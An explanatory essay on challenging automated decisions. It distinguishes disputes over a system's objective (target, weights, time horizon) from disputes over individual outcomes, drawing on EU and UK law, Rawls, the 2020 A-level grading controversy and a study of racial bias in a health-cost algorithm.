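# Contesting an algorithm's objective and contesting its individual decisions

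## What parts of an automated decision can be disputed?

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by a computer system, or by an official using the system's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, universities to fill their courses, cities to fine drivers, and hospitals to prioritize patients. Most of these systems only recommend a decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that officials can ignore the recommendation, but the resulting decisions are no less consequential.

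Every automated decision system has an objective, which is what its owners have set it to maximize or minimize. A bank may want to minimize defaults, and a health service may want to maximize the years of life its budget can buy. The objective includes the outcome the system measures, the weight given to each aim and each person's gain, the period over which benefits count, and any limits on what the system may do.

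Someone who loses out from an automated decision can dispute the decision itself or the system's objective. In a decision-level challenge, such as "You have my income wrong," they claim that the system's rules were applied wrongly to one person or applied to wrong facts. In an objective-level challenge, such as "You should not rank patients by how long they will live," they claim that the target, weights, time horizon or purpose is wrong even when the system works exactly as its owners intended. Rights of appeal mostly suit decision-level challenges.

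In 2019, the Australian government consulted the public on draft ethical principles for AI. One was contestability, the ability to challenge an algorithmic decision, and the draft allowed people to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 of the submissions. Some submitters wanted to extend the principle to the algorithm's design, including its features, training data and decision rules. Several warned that individuals would struggle to contest a design they could not see or understand, and one, from Deakin University, thought such challenges might need new institutions. Most pictured people contesting decisions through the review procedures that already exist for decisions by human officials.

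### From the record to the decision

People can dispute the recorded facts behind a decision. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes parking enforcement in Amsterdam, where cars with cameras patrol the streets, software reads the number plates of parked vehicles, and a national register shows whether each one has paid or has a permit. The driver has five minutes after the scan to pay. An inspector then looks at four photographs to check the plate and to see whether the car was, for instance, unloading or standing at a traffic light. The owner can appeal within six weeks on a website that shows the photographs. The photographs can settle whether the software misread a plate, but not whether the city should pursue the scheme's aims of using parking charges to get cars off its streets and clean its air.

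A loan decision, unlike a parking fine, depends on a forecast. Tajouri and colleagues use a loan as their running example. Their imaginary bank has a model, trained on past borrowers, that uses income, employment, debts and credit history to estimate an applicant's probability of default. One applicant starts from a base value of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, so the result is 0.8 and the bank refuses the loan. This applicant could dispute the income figure. Another applicant in the same paper accepts every recorded fact and the bank's wish to avoid defaults, but disputes the prediction, because a short illness caused the defaults and every payment since has arrived on time. The pattern in the data may not hold for this borrower. A reviewer can correct the prediction for one person, but if the model makes the same mistake about everyone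 who has recovered from an illness, the bank needs a better model.

A prediction leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold for acting on it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes a threshold of one half as a common recommendation, which means treating the patient if the illness is more likely than not. Panels that write clinical guidelines generally choose other values, and recommendations on bowel cancer screening imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for people aged 50 to 75.

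A decision threshold contains a judgment about whose losses matter and how much, so it belongs with the objective. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) describes a hypothetical stadium that uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. Let *p* be the probability that the person at the gate is a terrorist, *L* the loss from letting a terrorist in, and *F* the loss from turning an innocent fan away. Turning the person away is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). The vendor in the example treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so the threshold is one half. If letting a terrorist in were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be one in a hundred. Loi and colleagues note that security experts might well object to the vendor's assumption. Checking an individual face would not answer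 that objection. When a system ranks people for a fixed number of places, the number of places sets the cutoff, and the judgment about losses is part of the ranking instead.

Somebody also has to choose what to predict. The target variable is the measurable outcome that a model predicts or optimizes, and it is often a proxy for what people really want. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of graduation as a proxy for academic success and hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care. It calls the gap between the proxy and what it stands for a proxy-construct mismatch. The gap can also arise in mundane settings, such as Loi and colleagues' example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. Someone flying on free promotional tickets counts as lost if the airline defines a lost customer as one who brings in no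 revenue for a year, but not if the definition also requires that the person has stopped flying.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose the target a model predicts. They wanted a valid target, but also one that was simple, portable, easy to predict and feasible with their resources. Some swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a patient's place in a queue may depend on an outcome that someone picked partly because a model could forecast it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnography by Passi and Barocas, which similarly found that turning an organisation's goals into a technical target takes judgment and negotiation. Part of this work can now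 be left to language models, and the 2026 paper tests whether the analyses they write estimate the outcome that a high-stakes decision needs.

The last two parts of the objective are the weights and the time horizon. The weights can determine whether a programme that helps many people a little ranks above one that helps a few people a great deal. A slow remedy looks worthless if its benefits are counted for only a year.

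Finally, a person can object to the use of an automated system at all. France has allocated first-year university places through a national platform, Parcoursup, since 2018. Tajouri and colleagues report that rejected applicants and their parents often complain of a dehumanized process in which they cannot speak to anyone who runs the course. A family could accept every number in the procedure and still have this complaint, and correcting a school record would not resolve it.

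### The objective as a formula

Many systems that distribute something scarce follow a rule of this form:

choose the option *a* in *A* for which *w*₁*g*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*g*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ(*a*) is largest.

- *A* is the set of options open to the system. Limits work by removing options from it, for example those that would exceed a budget.
- *a* is one option, such as giving a hospital bed to a particular patient.
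- *n* is the number of people whose gains count.
- *g*ᵢ(*a*) is the predicted gain to person *i* from option *a*. For each year up to the time horizon, the system takes the predicted level of the target variable with the option, subtracts the predicted level without it, and adds up the differences.
- *w*ᵢ is the weight on person *i*'s gain.

The recorded facts and the prediction model determine the size of each gain, *g*, so a person who corrects a record changes a *g*. The objective is everything else in the formula: the unit in which *g* is measured, the number of years in the sum, the weights, the limits, and the list of people who count. A plain sum gives everyone a weight of 1, so a system has weights even if its owners have never discussed them. The decision to use a formula at all is not part of the formula.

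### One place and three applicants

In an invented case, a council has one place on a support programme and three applicants, A, B and C. It ranks them by the WELLBYs each would gain from the place. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Only the person who gets the place gains, so the council multiplies each applicant's predicted rise in satisfaction by the number of years it would last.

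| Applicant | Predicted change | Years | WELLBYs on the original records | WELLBYs after A's appeal | Original records, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| B | 7 to 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| C | 2 to 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 6.0 |

B wins on the original records, with a total of 6 to A's 4. Suppose A then shows that A's gain would last four years, not the two the council recorded. A's total doubles to 8, and A takes the place. This is a decision-level challenge, and it works as an appeal should, with the council correcting an entry and keeping its rule.

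C cannot do the same, because C's record is correct. C's grievance is that the council counts a point of satisfaction the same for someone at 2 as for someone at 7, and no document about C's life could prove that wrong. If the council multiplied each gain in the original records by (10 minus the starting score) divided by 5, the weights would be 1.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.6 for C. The totals would be 4.8, 3.6 and 6.0, and C would win without any change to the facts.

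Only a change of objective helps C, and not every change does. If the council counted only the first two years, the unweighted totals would be 4 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so A would win with no error in any record. The two kinds of challenge can also conflict. If the council adopts the new weights and also accepts A's correction, A's total is 9.6 and C loses again. B's file is accurate, but B loses the place in all of these variations.

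### Explanation and justification

Suppose C writes to the council and asks why. The council could reply that C's predicted gain was 3.75 WELLBYs and B's was 6, and that C would have beaten B if C's gain had lasted more than four years. Both statements are true and explain the result.

Alfrink and colleagues summarise Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's distinction between explanations and justifications. An explanation is descriptive and intrinsic, meaning that it describes how the system reached its result using only information from the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic, meaning that it gives reasons why the result is acceptable by an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical principle. Contesting a decision means arguing that it is inappropriate, so Henin and Le Métayer hold that a person needs a justification as well as an explanation.

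Loi and colleagues criticize counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to be different for them to get another result. These explanations identify the features that mattered in one case but don't justify judging people by those features. They also don't show patterns that appear only across many decisions, such as how errors are distributed between groups. Loi and colleagues want a system's owners to publish its goal, how they translated that goal into something measurable, evidence of how well the system achieves it, and proof that they apply the same rule to everyone. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

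The council's formula is so transparent that anyone can check its three multiplications, but this gives C no reason to accept that a point at the bottom of the scale should count the same as a point near the top. C's case supports the general argument by the ethicists Muralidharan and Savulescu that explaining why a decision is correct does more to make it contestable than revealing the algorithm's inner workings.

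Tajouri and colleagues accept the distinction but deny that a justification must cite an external norm. They think it succeeds if the person receiving it can find the reasons acceptable. They have in mind the French admissions system, where families lodge around 23,000 formal appeals a year. Single departments can face 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons, which they tend to answer with standard letters. Most rejected applicants believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. They don't claim that the platform is unlawful, so the designers' defence that it is lawful does not address their complaint.

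The argument is strong against justifications that cite the wrong norm, but weaker as support for making acceptance the test, because people sometimes accept false reasons. In Tajouri and colleagues' own example, a company rejects applicants from outside a wealthy district and says it wants to support the local economy, when the address may be a way to keep out poorer or minority candidates. An outside standard at least gives a third party a way to check the company's explanation.

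### Rawls on practices and the acts under them

The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar distinction decades before anyone applied it to software. *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular action under it. Rawls used "practice" to mean an activity structured by a system of rules, such as a game, a trial or a parliament.

Rawls gives the example of a son who asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father has to talk about protecting good people from bad ones. Rawls assigns the first question to the judge, who looks back at what J did, and the second to the legislator, who looks ahead to what the law will do for society. An official who hears A's appeal is in the judge's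 position, while C's complaint is for whoever chose the weights, who is in the legislator's position.

Rawls was defending utilitarianism against the charge that it would justify framing an innocent man whenever that deterred enough crime. He took utilitarianism as a test of whether something serves the good of society, and replied that the test applies to the institution. A system that let officials frame people at their discretion would be most unlikely to pass, because everyone would be unsure whether a convict was guilty and afraid of being next. A judge within the ordinary criminal law has no authority to rerun the test for each defendant. Similarly, the council may have adopted its formula to do the most good, but the caseworker is not entitled to give C the place because it seems best on this occasion.

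Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" distinguishes two views of what a rule is. On the summary view, rules summarize past decisions, and anyone may set one aside when it gives a poor answer. On the practice view, rules create the activity. A batter who asks for a fourth strike just this once, because it would be best on the whole, must be joking. He can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but that is an argument for changing the rule for every batter.

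Loi and colleagues consider the same request in an algorithmic setting, where a person accepts that a system is reasonable but still wants an exception. They imagine a hospital lottery for scarce life-saving resources in which the official in charge recognises the head physician's son and skips the draw. An exception for one person is arbitrary, and if everyone who wanted one could have it, the lottery would no longer work. So C cannot ask the council to multiply only C's gain by 1.6, and must ask for a rule that also multiplies A's gain by 1.2 and B's by 0.6.

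Not every scoring system is a practice in this strict sense. Rawls thought that some rules fit one view and some the other, and he expected borderline cases. If a caseworker may depart from the score, the score works more like a rule of thumb, and C can sensibly ask whether following it serves the council's purpose in this case. If the council's regulations give the place to the applicant with the highest score, the caseworker may not decide on that basis.

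Adding an exception to a rule can also turn part of a dispute about the objective into a dispute about the facts of a case. A practice may contain exceptions, such as for severe hardship, which Rawls treated as further details of the rule. Suppose the council added that anyone with a score below 3 goes first. C would then qualify, and if a clerk had wrongly recorded C's score as 3.5, C could appeal on the facts.

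Until the council does something of the kind, repeating that 6 is more than 3.75 will not answer C. Rawls wrote that citing the rules is "naturally to no avail" when the challenge is to the practice itself, and that whoever makes that challenge has taken on a different role, that of a critic or reformer. He denied that this was a conservative doctrine, since people can be as radical as they like about the practice. But his argument does not give C anywhere to take the complaint. C needs somebody with authority over the weights who is willing, or has a duty, to hear it.

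## What does a right to appeal an automated decision cover, and where does it stop?

C's most obvious option is to appeal. In late 2026, the main rights of this kind in Europe come from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, and Article 22C of the UK GDPR. They differ in who can use them and what an organisation must disclose, but each concerns a decision about one person.

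### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 goes back to a French law of 1978. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, that law barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. Both provisions address the concern that no human would answer for the outcome. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit or of an online credit application. European data protection authorities expect human involvement to be meaningful, so the article still applies if a clerk approves every score without looking.

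An organisation may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, the law itself must contain suitable safeguards. The council in the invented case is a public body and would probably rely on a law, so C's right to contest the decision might depend on the safeguards in that law.

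Only the person a decision concerns can use these rights, but the EU's Court of Justice has widened the range of organisations they can use them against. Its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a German who was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it produced scores and lenders made decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have faced a lender that could not explain the score and a bureau that had officially made no decision. The ruling also matters for disputes about objectives, because the bureau, not the lender, chooses what the score predicts.

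In February 2025, the court ruled on disclosure in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may help to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims a trade secret must submit the material to an authority or a court. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

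This is a right to an explanation in Henin and Le Métayer's sense. The customer learns which data counted and how, and can look for mistakes, but the agency does not have to defend its choice of what to predict. The same right would give C a clear account of how the council arrived at 3.75 WELLBYs, which C already has.

Article 22 does not specify what the human reviewer may change, on what grounds or by when. A bank that refused a loan could plausibly comply by having an employee check the inputs, read the applicant's letter and reapply the bank's usual lending policy. If the employee reverses the refusal, only that applicant gets the loan.

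The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Data protection authorities read the article as a ban with exceptions, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and Rijo notes that the Commission tried to change that reading. The member states seem not to have wanted this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the states' draft compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they cannot start talks with the European Parliament until the Parliament has agreed its own. The old text of Article 22 applies until the two reach a deal.

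### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers people whom Article 22 leaves out. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so a human may have made the decision. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises as including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

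Such a person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". On a generous reading, those elements include what the system was predicting, which would at least tell people what they could object to. But Article 86 doesn't give anyone the power to change the decision. Someone who objects after receiving the explanation has to use another procedure, such as an internal appeal or a court case. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect is likely to be limited for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

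It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The regulation does not settle whether this delays Article 86 too. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators did not change the article's own date.

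Under the same regulation, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still bring their systems into compliance by August 2030, but a private company's scoring system could stay outside Article 86 for as long as the company doesn't significantly change its design.

### Article 22C of the UK GDPR

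The United Kingdom replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo describes this as a move away from the EU's approach, since British law now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) lists the safeguards in Article 22C. The organisation must tell people about the decision, hear what they have to say, bring in a human if they ask for one, and let them challenge the outcome. If the council were British and its process solely automated, C would have all of these safeguards.

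C would lose the protections of Article 22C if a caseworker were meaningfully involved. Huq points out that the article does not apply to such decisions even when an AI system materially influences them. Suppose the council's caseworker reads every file, thinks about every score and follows the ranking nine times in ten. The formula would then determine most outcomes, yet applicants could not use Article 22C to contest them. They might still have an ordinary complaints procedure, and Huq argues that public authorities have a common-law duty to inquire into the reliability of the systems they rely on, which is a matter for the courts.

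The gap makes sense if the danger is that no human takes part in the decision, but much less sense for a complaint like C's, because even a thoughtful caseworker leaves the weights unchanged.

### Why an appeal normally leaves the objective alone

A reviewer usually applies the same rules as the original decision-maker, so a reviewer who took up C's file would multiply 1.5 points by 2.5 years and get 3.75 again. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on Australian administrative law for a model of how people might challenge algorithms. In an Australian merits review, the reviewer considers whether a decision was right given the facts, the law and the relevant policy, and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. The merits reviewer has more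 power over the outcome, but policy is still one of the things they apply. Australian tribunals may depart from a minister's policy when it would cause injustice in a particular case, but the next applicant still faces the same policy.

The remedy also covers only the person who appealed, so when A wins, the council corrects A's record and no one else's. Since there is only one place, B loses it if A wins, but B does not take part in A's appeal. A reviewer has good reason to consider only facts about A, because reweighing everyone's gains in a hearing that only one applicant attends would be unfair to the others.

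Some systems make even a single correction difficult. Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that the teachers could not meaningfully challenge their dismissals, because the company behind the model treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers were trying to check their own scores, which is an ordinary challenge to an individual decision.

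Finally, the GDPR's right of access lets people see only their own data. C can find out that the council recorded a starting score of 2 and a gain of 1.5, but not how often people who start at 2 lose to people who start at 7. An unfair formula can look harmless in a single file, particularly when it relies on a proxy. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that individual review may miss problems built into an algorithm, such as discriminatory bias. They suggest that an audit may be better at finding these, just as an ombudsman can investigate faults that no single complaint reveals.

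### Individual appeals and system-wide remedies

American policy proposals have mostly preferred audits and impact assessments to individual rights. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued against this in 2021. They regard the ability to challenge a serious decision by a government or a company as part of the rule of law. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their argument that a right to contest protects fairness, justice and consistency, lets people correct errors, and makes both the system and its results more legitimate. An audit may reduce future wrongful refusals without giving a hearing to anyone the system has already wrongly refused.

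Kaminski and Urban also describe how such rights differ. A law can set out the procedure in advance, with notices and deadlines, or it can state only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to others. It can also give people particular grounds on which to win, or only a process to go through. American law on credit card disputes gives cardholders both a timetable and a list of billing errors they can dispute. Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides little detail on either procedure or grounds. For C, the grounds matter more than the timetable, because a prompt hearing would not help if the only ground of appeal were an error in the record.

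Others think that review should focus on the whole system rather than on individual cases. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the flaws of machine-learning systems come from choices about data and design and show up across a whole population. He therefore wants courts and regulators to examine and change the system as a whole. Evelyn Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) makes a similar argument about content moderation, in which social media companies decide which posts to remove. Platforms make far too many decisions for anyone to hear each dispute properly, and every rule trades one kind of mistake for another. Restoring one person's post does not change the most important choices, such as how the company tunes an automated filter or which problems it assigns staff to. Douek wants regulators to examine those choices before the company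 applies them to millions of posts.

This argument is persuasive about where the faults are, but a system-wide remedy may also leave the objective unexamined. Lyons and colleagues describe an audit as measuring how well an algorithm performs against predefined goals. An auditor could examine thousands of the council's decisions and confirm that it always funds the largest number of WELLBYs, without asking whether it should. For C, such an audit would amount to an appeal covering more decisions.

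Defenders of individual appeals can reply that many appeals together may expose a bad rule. Suppose a bank's model misjudges borrowers who defaulted during a short illness and have since recovered. The bank refuses 10,000 loans a year, 200 of them because of this mistake, and one in twenty refused applicants appeals. That makes 500 appeals, about ten of them from people refused because of the mistake. If ten reviewers each see one of these, each may correct it without noticing a pattern. Someone who sorted all 500 appeals by subject would see ten successful appeals about the same problem and could ask about the other 190 people, who did not appeal.

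The reply works less well for challenges to the objective, because reviewers reject them. If a hundred people in C's position appeal and the council counts only successful appeals, it will count none of theirs. The council would also have to record rejected appeals, with the reasons people gave for appealing, and pass them to someone who can change the formula. A public register of appeals would let outsiders look for the same patterns.

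People who appeal are a poor sample of people with a grievance. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no answer. A low number of appeals may therefore mean that a rule is good or that people have given up on the procedure.

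### Three questions for telling the complaints apart

Complaints rarely arrive with a label, and the same letter may contain both kinds. Three questions help to separate them.

- Would perfect data and perfect prediction cure the complaint?
- Would the same remedy be owed to everyone in that position?
- Who has the authority to grant it?

"Perfect prediction" here means perfectly predicting whatever the system already predicts. If fixing the problem requires changing that target, the answer to the first question is no. "Everyone in that position" means everyone the rule treats the same way, whether or not their file contains a mistake.

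| Complaint | Would perfect data and prediction cure it? | Is the remedy owed to everyone in that position? | Who can grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "My gain would last four years, not two" | Yes | No, each person needs proof about their own record | The caseworker or a reviewer |
| Borrower: "I defaulted because I was ill, and I have recovered" | Yes | Yes, if the model misjudges all such borrowers | A reviewer for one loan, the bank's modellers for all of them |
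| C: "A point should count for more at the bottom of the scale" | No | Yes | Whoever sets the council's weights |

One question is not enough, as the borrower's case shows. The complaint affects a whole group, but a better model would satisfy the borrower, who doesn't object to the bank's aim. No improvement in the model would resolve C's complaint.

A person can correctly object to an algorithm's objective and still spend months appealing to a reviewer who has no power to change it.

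### A-level grades in England, 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19, including the A-levels on which English universities base most of their offers. Teachers instead estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The education secretary directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years' as far as possible. Teachers' estimates were too generous for that, so Ofqual relied mainly on a statistical model for large classes, though it used the estimates for very small ones.

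For each subject in each school, the model calculated the share of students who should get each grade:

*P* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

- *P* is the share of this year's students who get the grade.
- *C* is the share of the school's students who got it in recent years.
- *q* is the share expected to get it this year, judging by the students' results in earlier exams.
- *p* is the same expectation for the students of recent years.
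- *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could match to them.

Ofqual then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, and set grade boundaries to keep the national totals close to those of earlier years.

Suppose that 5% of a school's chemistry students had got the top grade, A\*, in previous years. Based on earlier exam results, 10% of this year's class would be expected to get an A\*, compared with 6% of the previous classes, and Ofqual can match 80% of the students to their earlier results. The share of A\* grades for this year's class is then 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 6), or 8.2%. In a class of 25, that makes two A\* grades, so the student whom the teachers ranked third would not get one, however good that student was.

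England's 2020 A-level results came out on 13 August, and about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students could not appeal for themselves, but their school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or misapplied the procedure. Shortly before results day Ofqual, the exam regulator, also let schools argue that their past results were a poor guide, for example because a single-sex school had become mixed. Nobody could appeal against the teachers' ranking, or against the use of a school's past results as such, so a student could have accurate data and still have no ground of appeal.

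The answer to the first of the three questions depends on the student's complaint. A perfect prediction of each student's exam result would have satisfied a brilliant student at a school with weak results who complained that the model had underestimated them, but not a student who thought a grade should reward work actually done, because nobody had sat the exam. The other two answers are clearer. Any remedy owed to the third-ranked chemist was also owed to students across the country who were held back by their school's record, and only Ofqual and the education secretary could grant it.

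The government first tried to address the anger through individual appeals. Just before results day, the education secretary promised that students could rely on their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and suspended them within hours. Two days later the government and Ofqual dropped the model and awarded each student the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade. By then students had protested in the streets, lawyers had threatened to sue, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar scheme. Ofqual's chair acknowledged that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence.

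The new rule applied to every student, including those who had never complained. It also abandoned the education secretary's aim of keeping grades comparable between years. About 38% of A-level entries in England received an A or A\*, up from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for many more students who had met the terms of their offers. The regulator's wish to keep grades comparable was reasonable, and its critics had won a dispute about how much weight comparability should have against fairness to the students of 2020. The exam boards had barely begun to hear appeals, so it is impossible to know how broadly a sympathetic reviewer might have interpreted the grounds for appeal.

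### Health costs and health needs

In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more help with appointments. The system scored patients by predicting their healthcare costs for the following year, on the theory that the people who need the most care cost the most. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered their patients between the 55th and 97th.

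The researchers compared patients with the same score, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The system did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A system that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the hospital had removed the gap in illness between patients with the same score, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

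An appeal was unlikely to uncover the disparity. The programme never contacted the patients who missed out, so they had no refusal to appeal. A patient who had somehow obtained the score could have checked every bill behind it and found no mistake, because the pattern appeared only when someone compared thousands of files. Doctors had a say in many of the cases, but the study found that their choices corrected only a small part of the disparity.

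The complaint would have stood even if the data and the predictions of cost had been perfect. Every patient whose bills understated their illness was owed the same remedy, and only the company that made the system and the hospitals that used it could provide it. By all three questions, this was an objective-level challenge. Yet much of the dispute was factual. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and data can settle whether cost tracks need equally well for Black and white patients. In this case, the data showed that it does not. People with very different values could accept that finding, which makes a bad proxy easier to challenge than a bad weight.

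The facts alone could not determine what the model should predict instead of cost. In versions the researchers trained on the same patients, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. But a count of conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as failing kidneys. It also favours the sickest patients, who are not necessarily the ones a nurse's phone calls would help most. A hospital manager might reply that the programme exists to save money, so the finding about illness does not show that the system failed, and anyone who rejects that reply is arguing about what the programme is for.

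The researchers took their results to the company, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Black patients had more chronic illness than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that excess by 84%. The new target still gave cost some weight, and nobody could determine how much weight it should have by measuring bias.

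## Why should people be able to dispute the objective, and what speaks against it?

Somebody had to choose how much weight cost should keep in the new target. Several arguments conclude that the people affected should be able to dispute such a choice. Most come from political philosophy and concern governments, so they apply less directly to companies, though a credit bureau can affect someone's life as much as a public office can.

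### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that elections are only half of democracy. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he argues from public reasons, meaning considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public decisions, even if people weigh them differently. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments should adopt the policies that public reasons support, and no others.
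2. Elections help governments to find such policies, because parties compete to propose them.
3. Elections do not reliably stop policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected elite.
4. People can stop those policies if they can challenge them before an impartial body with some prospect of success.
5. So a democracy needs ways to challenge decisions as well as elections.

*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) compares elected representatives to authors, and the citizens who challenge them to newspaper editors. Editors sometimes reject or rewrite an article, but they also influence articles they never touch, because authors anticipate their objections. If the council's analysts expect someone to ask why a point of satisfaction counts the same at 2 as at 7, they have a reason to think about it before they set the weights. This influence is hard to measure, because a council that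 never changes its formula may have anticipated every good objection or may be ignoring them all.

Pettit would admit C's complaint, because his public reasons include objections that a policy will make life difficult for people who are poor or belong to an ethnic minority. B could not object to the new weights merely because B would lose the place under them. But Pettit also expects people who agree on which considerations are relevant to keep disagreeing about how much each one matters. He would settle such disagreements by a fair procedure, such as a vote among representatives or a referral to an impartial umpire. C and the council disagree in this way, so Pettit's argument gives C a claim to a hearing and an answer, but not to the new weights.

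The council could instead put its formula to a popular vote. Pettit objects that people can challenge a decision by argument only if it rests on reasons, and decisions made by a series of votes may not. Suppose three residents vote on three questions about the support programme.

| Resident | Is the programme for the worst off? | If it is, should low scorers count for more? | Should low scorers count for more? |
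|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. C would have nobody to argue with, because no one holds the combination of views that won. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no voting procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can avoid this for every possible set of opinions. Pettit therefore wants elected representatives to make most decisions, because a small organised group can notice an inconsistency and repair it.

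### Reasons that people could accept

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, considers a dispute between a bank and an applicant it has refused credit. The bank's credit model relies on assumptions about facts and values that reasonable people can reject. Asking the bank for reasons is only a formality if its own standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone with unusual views can block even an accurate and responsible system. Binns concludes that the bank must justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept despite their other disagreements.

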